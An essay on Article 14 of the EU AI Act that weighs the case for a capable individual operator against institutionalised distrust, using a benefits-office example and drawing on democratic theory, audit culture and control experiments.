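# Human oversight of AI as institutionalised distrust: the case for checks on the overseers and what it means for Article 14 of the EU AI Act

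## What Article 14 asks for and why its meaning is disputed

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which must meet the Act's strictest design and use requirements. Readers of the article disagree about what effective oversight takes. Some think it takes a competent person with the power to overrule the system or switch it off, while others think someone must also oversee that person.

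In one example from the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guidance page on high-risk uses, an AI system works out whether a claimant qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and for how much, then recommends a decision that a caseworker can confirm or reject. Suppose the caseworker has a long queue, the system is usually right, and she has to fill in a form to reject a recommendation but not to confirm one. She may well end up confirming nearly everything, including the refusal of a claimant who was entitled to the money. Officially, a person will have made that decision, but the office may have nobody checking how well she oversees the system.

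### Which systems the article covers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes by which a system becomes high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where EU product safety law already requires an outside assessment. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives software for robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second covers specific uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list is closed, so a system used in one of these areas for an unlisted purpose is not high-risk under Annex III.

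The unemployment system is on the list whether or not a caseworker is involved. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system, and the European Commission considers that a provider cannot escape it "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Article 14 goes further than EU data protection law because it also covers systems that only make recommendations. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and critics have long complained that a nominal human signature might be enough to get around it.

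A provider can, however, take a listed system out of the high-risk category if it does only narrow or preparatory work and does not profile people. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that summarises medical reports for a caseworker who decides on healthcare benefits. The tool qualifies partly because the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It is therefore exempt from the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, on the assumption that the caseworker will read the reports, but sceptics about individual overseers doubt that busy caseworkers do so.

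### What the four main paragraphs require

The Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer, both defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its authority. The company that sells the unemployment system is its provider, and the benefits office is its deployer. An office that commissions its own system and runs it under its own name is both.

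Under paragraph 1 of Article 14, developers must design and build a high-risk system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This is the current wording, which the European Commission's *Article 14* takes from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers both normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that one could predict from ordinary human behaviour. Under the same paragraph, oversight matters most where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. It is therefore partly a backstop and has to work on the cases those requirements missed.

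Paragraph 3 requires the measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It divides them into two types, and a system may have either or both. The provider builds the first type into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies the second in advance for the deployer to carry out. In the benefits office, the first type might be a screen that shows the grounds for each recommendation beside a working "reject" button. The second might be an instruction that the caseworker open the claimant's file before she confirms a refusal. Because the provider identifies both types, oversight depends a good deal on how well a software company can anticipate conditions in an office it does not run. The deployer has some discretion, since under Article 26 it chooses competent, trained and authorised people for the task and organises its own resources.

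Paragraph 4 describes what those people must be in a position to do. The provider has to supply the system in such a way that they can:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on the output of an automated system;
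- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider must enable all five "as appropriate and proportionate". For example, a stop button matters a great deal on a surgical robot, but less in a benefits office, where each recommendation already waits for someone to click and the power to override matters most.

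Item (b) describes a state of mind, whereas the other items describe skills or powers. The paragraph singles out systems that inform or recommend, like the one in the unemployment case, so the legislature plainly saw the danger of a caseworker who confirms everything. But its remedy is awareness, and a caseworker can know that people defer too much to computers and still defer, particularly late in the day with many files left. On a narrow reading, a page in the training manual would satisfy (b), regardless of how caseworkers then behaved.

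### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight often sort arrangements by how closely the person is involved. A human "in the loop" takes part in each decision, as the caseworker does when every claim needs her click to go through. A human "on the loop" watches an automated process and steps in when something looks wrong. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law firm's explanation, adds a more distant arrangement, human in command, in which people decide whether to use the system at all and need not follow its individual processes. In its example, an AI system awards pay rises, and the overseer makes sure only that the overall pattern stays within a set level of parity, without reviewing individual awards.

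Article 14 uses none of these labels, and the abilities it lists fit more than one of them. The power to disregard a particular output suits somebody in the loop, while monitoring for anomalies and pressing stop suit somebody on the loop. Since the measures must match the system's autonomy and context, the choice of role seems to depend on the case.

The choice also affects which mistakes a person can notice. The caseworker in the loop sees one claimant at a time. If the system wrongly refuses slightly more claims from part-time workers, each refusal may look reasonable on its own, and only someone who reviews hundreds of decisions would see the pattern. A supervisor who looks only at totals may notice the pattern but miss the one claimant whose employer sent in the wrong dates.

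### "Effectively", without a test

Paragraph 1 uses the word "effectively", but the article does not explain how to measure effectiveness. It sets no maximum error rate, minimum time per case or required qualification. Its only numerical rule, in paragraph 5, generally requires two people to separately confirm a match made by remote biometric identification.

The gap is easy to underrate because the five abilities look like a test. Suppose the unemployment system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. In one office, the caseworker rejects those 50, and every claimant gets the right decision. In a second office, the caseworker rejects 50 sound recommendations and confirms all the faulty ones, which leaves 100 wrong decisions, twice as many as the system would have made alone. Both caseworkers overrode the system in 5 per cent of cases, and both may have had the same training,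 on-screen explanations and working button. An inspector checking the list in paragraph 4 might find no difference between the two offices.

Paragraph 2 helps somewhat because it gives oversight a purpose, which is to minimise risk, but the article does not specify what the result should be compared with. The comparison might be with the system running alone, a test the second office would fail. It might instead be with the best arrangement the office could reasonably afford, and then even a fairly good caseworker could fall short if a weekly check of a sample of her decisions would have caught much more.

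Commission guidelines may fill in some of this. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which include human oversight, and its May 2026 draft on classification left the high-risk requirements to those later guidelines. Such guidelines are not binding, as the Commission noted in that draft. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

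### A person's task or an organisation's property

Behind the missing test is a disagreement about what oversight is. The operator-control view treats it as the work of an identified person who understands the system's output and can override or stop it, and holds that the law should ensure this person is capable and well equipped. The institutional view treats oversight as a property of the organisation. It draws on institutionalised distrust, an idea from democratic theory. This means designing offices and procedures on the assumption that officeholders may be incompetent or badly motivated, so that people can have good reason to trust the institution. Effective oversight then includes checks on the overseers, such as audits and appeals. Both views find support in the wording of Article 14. Paragraph 4 covers what natural persons must be able to do, while paragraphs 1 and 2 set a standard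 and a purpose that a capable person may still fail to achieve. For example, a benefits office might have a trained caseworker, a clear screen and a working "reject" button, but nobody who ever reviews what she confirms. That office has probably done what Article 14 requires on the operator-control view, but only about half of it on the institutional view.

### When the rules apply

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk rules, which include Article 14, were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for systems in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. For machinery, the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

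The amending regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. Raposo (2026), who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only gained time. That is a fair description for human oversight, at least, because the wording of Article 14 did not change. Providers and deployers of Annex III systems have sixteen more months to prepare for a standard that is no clearer than before.

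Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records, and the Council completed the adoption on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service timeline with an update from October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May. That cannot be right, because Parliament had not yet adopted its position, and "May" is probably a slip for "June". The regulation's title carries the date 8 July, which appears to be the day of signature. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported.

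The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the application date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. An unemployment system that a benefits office installs in the autumn of 2027 and never significantly alters could therefore run for almost three years before Article 14 requires anyone to make its oversight effective.

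## The case for a capable individual operator

Once Article 14 applies, the obvious way to comply will be to put a capable person in charge of each high-risk system. On the operator-control view, this is also the right way, because someone has to be able to act in time to prevent harm, know the individual case and answer for the result, and only a particular person close to the decision can do all three.

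Timing is the strongest part of the argument. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) imagine a factory robot that is milliseconds away from severely injuring a worker when the person overseeing it presses the stop button. An audit of the robot's logs the following week may find out what went wrong, and may well prevent the next injury, but it would come too late to prevent the first. Appeals have the same weakness, since a court that quashes a wrongful detention cannot give back the months spent in a cell.

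The argument is somewhat weaker where a later correction can repair the harm. A benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim can pay the arrears after an appeal. But appeals take time, and the arrears won't restore a flat that the claimant lost while waiting, so it is still better to catch the mistake before the office sends the refusal.

The person on the spot may also have information the system lacks. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo, which a judge can see and a risk score usually leaves out. (It adds that judges pick up noise, such as a defendant's demeanour, and that tiredness affects them.) A caseworker might learn on the phone that a claimant's employer went bankrupt and never sent the final payslip.

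Somebody also has to answer for the decision. A claimant who asks why the office refused her should be able to get an explanation from a person who considered her case, and a caseworker who expects that question has a reason to examine the case properly. The German justice ministry treats this as a constitutional matter in the courts. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, the ministry insists that a human must make the final decision in a legal dispute and account for it personally.

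Someone who holds the operator-control view can accept that many overseers now do the job badly, and conclude that offices should choose, train and equip them better.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues, who come from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They hold that a person oversees effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

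Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its output and report problems to the provider. The condition fails if the stop button does not work, or if the organisation ignores whatever the overseer does. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options" and distinguish them from real but unattractive options, such as halting an entire production line. A caseworker whose manager complains about every rejection is probably somewhere between the two.

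To have epistemic access, an overseer must know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would avert it. An overseer who has only a few seconds to react to a warning may lack this access, however well she understands the system in general. A judge who sees a "high risk" score alongside the file may also lack it, because the score draws her attention to whatever in the file agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues also point out that an overseer may need to understand the system's inputs, which Article 14(4) does not mention. For example, a caseworker can interpret a recommendation correctly but miss that the employer sent in the wrong dates.

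Self-control, in their sense, is the ability to decide on any available course of action and then follow through. Their example of failure is a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. She may have a working override and know exactly when to use it, but fail to act because she isn't paying attention. Severe lack of sleep can also undermine self-control. The fault often lies in the job, and a more conscientious person might do it only slightly better.

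The last requirement is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer must want to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has a working override, understands the system and pays attention, all of which make him more dangerous. Ordinary conflicts of interest can also do damage. A personnel manager may have to find the best candidates and correct unfairness in the hiring system, and these duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper. An overseer who has to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output through because she fears she could not explain herself well.

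On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This gives operator control much of its appeal, because the person who can prevent the harm can also fairly be held responsible for it.

The four conditions show where Article 14's list of abilities is thin. They do not supply the test that the article lacks, because Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given use requires. The powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the abilities to understand and interpret it correspond to epistemic access, but fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the text. Sterz and colleagues look to training, motivation, job design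 and a sense of accountability to fill that gap. These might help a bored caseworker, but they would probably do little about the racist in the admissions office, who will not report himself and whom the university is likely to discover only if someone else looks at his decisions. The requirement that operators have fitting intentions is therefore one reason to check them.

### What the 2026 framework adds

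*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions with a framework that came out of a 2025 research seminar. Johann Laux of the University of Oxford, who brought the idea of institutionalised distrust into the debate on Article 14, is a co-author.

Their definition measures oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a useful change because it distinguishes a caseworker who rejects the system's faulty recommendations from one who rejects the same number of sound ones. The framework also sets out three levels of ambition. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the next, she detects and corrects the system's errors. At the most demanding, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

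Gaube and colleagues set out in more detail what monitoring and intervention require. To monitor a system, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they must be able and willing to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. An override that takes an hour of paperwork may not be feasible for someone with forty files to finish.

The larger addition is that oversight may need several layers. In one of their examples, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting the tool's report on a particular patient. In systemic oversight, which works over days or weeks, a clinical safety officer watches for emerging patterns of error, and a developer might eventually retrain the tool. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, for example when a compliance officer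 requires the hospital to have the tool retrained. Information also passes between the layers, so a radiologist who keeps seeing the same mistake can report it to people with the power to fix its cause.

This already covers much more than the individual operator. Systemic overseers may change the task, the people or the organisation as well as the AI system, and in the radiology example a senior radiologist audits diagnostic decisions. Still, the paper focuses mainly on real-time oversight, and the other layers exist largely because some errors show up only in aggregate or require powers to correct that front-line staff lack. An organisation could divide the work this way while fully trusting everyone involved. Institutionalised distrust is based on the further worry that the radiologist or the safety officer may be careless or have the wrong incentives. Gaube and colleagues recognise this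 problem and mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, but their layers do not require that someone check every overseer's work.

### Judges as the test case

A capable individual is most likely to be enough to oversee an AI system in a courtroom. Judges have long legal training and the authority to reject any recommendation, and their independence protects them from managers who want cases decided quickly. The AI Act classifies systems that support judicial decision-making as high-risk, and a court may be tempted to have the judge who uses such a system also oversee it.

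In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) considers that arrangement, finds the task "too big for judges-in-the-loop alone", and proposes another way of involving judges. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, because judges may lack full control over the systems, and recommends dedicated oversight bodies.

The four conditions help to explain why the job is so hard. A judge's authority over the case lets her disregard a risk score, but she usually cannot retrain the software, move the threshold for "high risk" or cancel the contract. Her expertise is in law, and like the caseworker she sees one case at a time, so she may miss a pattern of errors. Some of the evidence does not exist. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released, so a judge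 who wrongly follows a high score may never find out. She also oversees a system that she uses herself, so part of her task is to notice when she relies on it too much.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose evidence on criminal risk scores is mostly American, find that judges often override the scores and show little sign of over-relying on them. But judges differ in how well they override. In one study the paper discusses, of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details in the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges more often jailed defendants with an out-of-state address, although this predicted misconduct poorly. The sample is small, so this is only suggestive. But a judge in the weaker group could have the same authority and legal training as her better colleagues, and she could not tell from her own courtroom which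 group she was in.

AlgoSoc's description of a Dutch research project, *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, raises the related worry that uneven use of discretion could make justice unequal and cancel out any gain in consistency from automation. Experiments might show which arrangement works best, but they are hard to run in court, where a litigant can lose her liberty if one fails.

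Judicial independence shields a judge from pressure to accept the system's output, but it also limits what anyone else can do if she uses the system badly. A court president who told her to override less often would come close to deciding her cases. An outside body could inspect the software freely, but would have to be much more careful when scrutinising the judge. The judicial example therefore supports giving the operator control over individual decisions, but counts against leaving oversight of the whole system to the same person.

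### The operator as a moral crumple zone

Making one person answerable also risks leaving her to take the blame for things she could not control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

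One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water in the secondary cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators, misled by their instruments, thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

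Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems too, but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made serious mistakes. But they had to infer the level of cooling water from an auxiliary tank that stayed full throughout. The clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

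Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) calls the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, "the clearest example". Work in Progress' *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017) describes how interactions between the pilots and the aircraft's technology turned a fairly benign situation into a catastrophe. Elish sees the same risk in self-driving cars. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, soon faced possible criminal charges. A caseworker whose name is on a wrongful refusal could be in a similar position if the provider set the threshold badly and the office gave her four minutes per file.

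Defenders of operator control can fairly reply that a moral crumple zone is operator control done badly. On Sterz and colleagues' account, a person who lacks causal power, epistemic access or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome. On this view, the remedy is to give operators more authority, more time and better training. An organisation can let overseers slow the system down, have them practise on real system errors, or show them the output only after they have formed their own view. At Three Mile Island, a direct reading of the water level might have helped more than a second person misled by the same instruments.

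But the operator cannot provide any of this herself. Her employer decides how much time she gets, and the provider decides what appears on her screen. An employer that saves money on staff and expects the caseworker to be blamed for mistakes has little reason to change. Someone has to check the employer as well, because otherwise any improvement will depend on the goodwill of the people who benefit from not making it.

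### Concentrated or diffused responsibility

Adding more people can create the opposite problem. If a caseworker knows that a supervisor, an auditor and an appeals board may all review her decision, she may check it less carefully, and they may assume that she has already done the work. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, they found this risk in the hiring case, where responsibility could diffuse across just two formally designated overseers. They were documenting a design, so their work does not show how often such arrangements fail in practice, but it does suggest that the problem can appear with very few layers of oversight.

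Defenders of layered oversight can answer that responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. Sterz and colleagues allow that an overseer and a deployer may both be responsible for the same risk, provided that each has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. That is right, but a badly designed system may leave nobody with all three, so that each party has a truthful excuse. A caseworker, for example, can stop a particular refusal but cannot see that the system is refusing too many part-time workers. The auditor sees the pattern three months later, after the letters have gone out. The provider could correct the fault in an afternoon but has not been told about it.

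Gaube and colleagues recommend clearer roles and explicit allocation of tasks. In the benefits office, the caseworker might be responsible for reading the file, her manager for giving her enough time to read it, and the provider for the threshold. The auditor would have to report any pattern to a named person with the power to suspend the system. Even so, a claimant needs one office that must answer her complaint whoever made the mistake, so that she does not have to work out who was at fault.

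## How democratic theory builds distrust into institutions

An office that checks neither its caseworkers nor their managers depends on all of them being competent and wanting to do the job well. Writers on constitutions have generally thought this too much to expect of people with power over others, so they recommend institutionalised distrust.

### Checks on people in power

James Madison made the classic case for building distrust into institutions in *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed United States constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and if angels governed, they would need no controls. Because people govern people, he argued, a constitution must first give the government enough power to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. Madison regarded the government's dependence on the people as the main control,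 but thought experience had shown that "auxiliary precautions" were also needed.

Madison proposed dividing power between departments and giving the people in each both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. A legislator who wants to keep her own influence will then object when the president takes too much power. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". The scheme can work without public-spirited officials as long as rivals have a reason to object. An auditor who hopes to work for the same client next year may have the power to object but little reason to use it.

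Jeremy Bentham, writing in the 1820s, called checks on officials "securities against misrule" and relied heavily on publicity, since officials tend to behave better when others can see what they do. Jon Elster's 2013 book *Securities Against Misrule*, which takes its title from Bentham, advises designers of institutions mainly to remove what makes people decide badly, such as self-interest and prejudice, because they cannot reliably pick good decision-makers and often disagree about what a good outcome would be. This advice suits AI oversight rather well. Even if the managers of a benefits office never agree on the fairest way to assess claims, they can probably agree not to pay caseworkers a bonus for each file they close.

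Madison, Bentham and Elster mainly wanted to prevent abuse. Braithwaite (1998), an Australian criminologist, added an argument about trust. Distrust damages relations between people who live or work together, so they need to trust each other, but the more they do, the more likely it is that someone will betray that trust. Braithwaite's solution is to build distrust deeply into institutions so that people can safely trust each other in daily life. In one of his examples, seating twelve jurors instead of one protects a court against the chance that some are corruptible. No juror has reason to feel insulted, because the court would have seated twelve whoever they were. Similarly, a benefits office could have someone reread a random sample of every caseworker's decisions without suspecting any caseworker in particular.

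### Sztompka's two paradoxes

The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka, in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* (1997), explains how this might work across a whole society. He thinks that people's trust in each other and in institutions depends on how trustworthy the other side seems, a general readiness to trust that they acquire while growing up, and the "culture of trust" around them. A culture of trust is a group's shared norm that one should ordinarily trust others, and it puts some pressure on each member to do so. Where everyone follows the norm, a customer who slowly recounts her change in front of the shop owner may seem rude.

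A society's history and its present institutions both shape this culture. Sztompka considers it the part of trust that politics can most easily influence, which makes sense because a parliament can reform the courts much faster than it can change how people bring up their children.

Sztompka's first paradox is that democracy breeds a culture of trust by institutionalising distrust. People trust more readily where the rules are clear and stable, and where they can see what officials do and hold them to account. Democracy helps to create these conditions through arrangements that are each based on a suspicion. Elections and fixed terms guard against rulers who are reluctant to give up power. Divided powers guard against institutions that try to expand and take every decision themselves. Independent courts and the right to sue guard against officials who break the law, and open communication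 guards against those who would hide their mistakes. Johann Laux counts twelve such principles, which also include legitimacy, collective decisions, judicial review, due process, civic rights, law enforcement and equal treatment, and condenses them to six for AI oversight.

Democratic theory builds distrust into institutions through checks, such as appeals, that insure people who take the risk of trusting. Suppose a claimant can either rely on the benefits office to handle her claim properly or pay an adviser €100 to make sure that it does. If she relies on the office, she saves €100 when it treats her well and loses €400 when it does not. Relying on it is worthwhile only if she thinks it is more than 80 per cent likely to treat her well. If she could recover €300 of the loss on appeal, she would risk only €100, and any likelihood above 50 per cent would be enough. She could reasonably trust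 the office sooner, although she had learned nothing new about its staff. The prospect of an appeal may also make the staff more careful. A culture of trust involves more than such calculations, since people absorb it as a norm, but the norm probably won't last if those who follow it keep losing money.

According to the second paradox, democracy best supports the culture of trust when institutionalised distrust remains a "potential insurance" that people use sparingly and only after significant breaches of trust. For example, citizens can be fairly sure that the law applies to ministers if the courts convict one once in a generation. Courts that convicted a minister every month would still be doing their job, but citizens would reasonably conclude that their ministers were dishonest.

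A safeguard may go unused because officials behave well or because nobody is checking on them, and citizens often cannot tell which. For example, a benefits office that has never found a careless caseworker may have none, or it may never have looked for one.

### Trustworthy institutions and distrustful citizens

The paradoxes are less strange once we separate an institution's design from what citizens think of it. An institution is trustworthy if its staff are competent and honest enough, and its safeguards good enough, for people to rely on it safely. Citizens may not trust a trustworthy institution, or may trust an untrustworthy one. They may also actively distrust an institution, which is worse than having no opinion of it.

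Bertsou (2019), in *Rethinking political distrust*, thinks that defenders of distrust often confuse safeguards built into institutions with distrust among citizens. She agrees that democracies should build suspicion of power into their institutions, a tradition she calls "liberal distrust", but says its purpose is to avoid a distrustful population. Once the safeguards exist, the system needs citizens to trust it. Citizens who still don't must think either that the officials and their results are bad or that the safeguards do not work. In her view, controls are not themselves a form of distrust, and distrust of government takes hold when they are missing or broken.

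Political distrust, as Bertsou defines it, involves an expectation of harm, based on a judgement that officials are incompetent, behave unethically or pursue interests opposed to the citizen's own, and often several of these at once. A claimant who has never dealt with the benefits office may simply lack trust in it, while one who believes its staff look for excuses to refuse people like her distrusts it. Bertsou treats such distrust as a threat because it reinforces itself. Distrustful citizens stop cooperating with government, which makes it harder to govern well, and poor government gives them more reason to distrust it.

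She accepts that distrust is sometimes justified, especially among groups that face discrimination, and that it can lead to reform. But citizens usually can't avoid dealing with their state. Someone who distrusts a car dealer can go to another, whereas the claimant can't take her claim to a rival benefits office.

Certifying an AI system does not settle whether people should trust those who use it. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that estimates a person's risk of future illness. Independent agencies have certified that it meets various requirements, but a health insurer uses it to raise premiums. A customer would still have good reason for distrust, because the insurer makes more money if the system overestimates her risk. Better software would not remove that conflict of interest, though an outside check on how the insurer uses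 the estimates might reduce it.

The evidence on whether trustworthy institutions produce trust is rather discouraging. In *Worrying about trust* (2007), Sztompka himself described it as a puzzle that trust in rulers and their institutions had steadily declined while democracy spread across the world. Warren, in *Democracy and Trust* (1999), summarises Ronald Inglehart's analysis of surveys in 41 countries during the 1990s. Inglehart found that trust between people was associated with economic development and a country's religious tradition, and that democratic institutions did little to cause it. This counts directly against the first paradox, though not decisively, because the surveys cover only a few years and a culture of trust might take generations to grow.

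Some theorists doubt that trust in government is a sensible aim. In the book that Warren edited, Russell Hardin argues that ordinary citizens cannot know enough about thousands of officials to have grounds for trusting them. On this view, falling trust may show that citizens are becoming more sophisticated. Claus Offe replies that people can trust an institution in a different sense, by understanding its purpose and seeing that those who work in it treat its norms as binding.

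The case for checks on AI overseers does not depend on settling this dispute. If a weekly review leads a benefits office to make fewer wrongful refusals, it helps even claimants who have never heard of it. But the evidence does undermine the further claim that the public will notice the improvement and become more trusting as a result.

### Audit culture

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, that the spread of accountability systems in public life had undermined trust. She thought such systems encourage people to put on a show of accountability. BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002) quoted her complaint that public servants had to account "in excessive and sometimes irrelevant detail to regulators and inspectors", but the programme's page, written by a former inspector, defended the culture of accountability. Michael Power,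 a professor of accounting, had argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's records of its own controls instead of its work, so organisations learn to produce records that are easy to audit.

This could easily happen in a benefits office. Suppose the auditors want proof that caseworkers read each file before confirming a refusal, so the software records whether they opened it. Caseworkers soon learn to open and close each file without reading it. The log is perfect but the refusals are no better, and the manager sincerely tells claimants that someone reads every file. In one respect this is worse than having no audit, because the manager has false evidence that oversight works.

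O'Neill supported what she called "intelligent accountability", which leaves professionals some room for judgement and relies on people who understand their work. Her criticism is a good reason to be careful about what auditors measure. It applies less to a reviewer who takes twenty claims, reads the files and decides each one afresh, since no caseworker can satisfy that reviewer by opening and closing a file. Such a review costs more than inspecting a log because it needs someone who knows benefits law and has time to read, so offices will be tempted to inspect the log instead.

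### The hidden costs of control

Checks might also make conscientious people less willing to do their best. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in a 2006 experiment. One participant, the agent, had 120 units of money and decided how many to give to another, the principal. The experimenters doubled each gift, so an agent who gave 20 kept 100, and the principal received 40. The principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum gift. The minimum was 5 units in one version of the experiment (140 participants), 10 in another (144) and 20 in a third (134). Each pair interacted only once, and agents stated what they would give with and without the minimum before learning the principal's decision.

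A purely selfish agent gives nothing when left free and only the minimum when forced, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose a minimum. But when principals imposed a minimum of 5 or 10, a clear majority of agents gave less than when left free, and principals earned less on average. A minimum of 20 made selfish agents give enough to roughly offset what principals lost from the others. Most principals anticipated the reaction to the two lower minimums and left the agents free. By analogy, a caseworker who used to read files carefully because her manager trusted her might do only what the checklist requires once someone starts to check her work.

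The result has not held up very well. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the two lower-minimum versions in three experiments with 364 students in Germany and Italy. Most of the hidden costs were small and rarely outweighed the benefit of control. When asked about imaginary jobs, however, the same students reported significantly less motivation under a controlling employer, much as in the original study. In a further experiment with 228 participants, who received a flat fee whatever they chose, the hidden costs did outweigh the benefits. Aversion to control was thus more common when no real earnings depended on the choices. This is a reason for caution about surveys in which staff predict that audits would demotivate them.

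The effect of control also depends on who imposes it and why. In another version of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, the minimum of 10 applied automatically, and the negative effect vanished. Burdin, Halliday and Landini, in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, compared control by the principal with control by a third party and concluded that agents reward a principal who chooses to trust them but do not punish one who chooses control. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, found that control had a smaller negative effect where agents were likely to consider it legitimate, for example because it did not single anyone out.

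A legal duty to review every caseworker's decisions is closer to these cases than to a manager suddenly deciding to watch one employee. The comparison is loose, because a minimum payment in a game among strangers is quite different from a colleague's review of professional judgement. Still, the experiments give little reason to expect that a general check required by law would make most overseers careless.

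### Do routine audits break the second paradox?

Taken literally, Sztompka's second paradox seems to rule out routine audits. He wanted people to use institutionalised distrust sparingly and after significant breaches, but a weekly review of caseworkers' decisions is frequent and happens whether or not there has been a breach. An office that followed him strictly would wait until something had gone badly wrong before reviewing decisions.

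A corrupt minister has political opponents and journalists looking for evidence, but nobody may notice when a person overseeing an AI system fails. A caseworker who confirms a wrongful refusal sends a letter that looks just like a correct one, and the claimant may assume the computer was right. Madison could count on rivals to expose abuses, but the caseworker usually has none, so the office has to appoint someone to check the caseworker's decisions.

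A better reply is that checks can be permanent, and only sanctions, such as removing an official in disgrace or sending one to prison, should be rare in a healthy democracy. Sztompka's own list of principles includes periodic elections, which take place on schedule whether or not the government has betrayed anyone, so he can hardly have meant that every check should operate only after a scandal.

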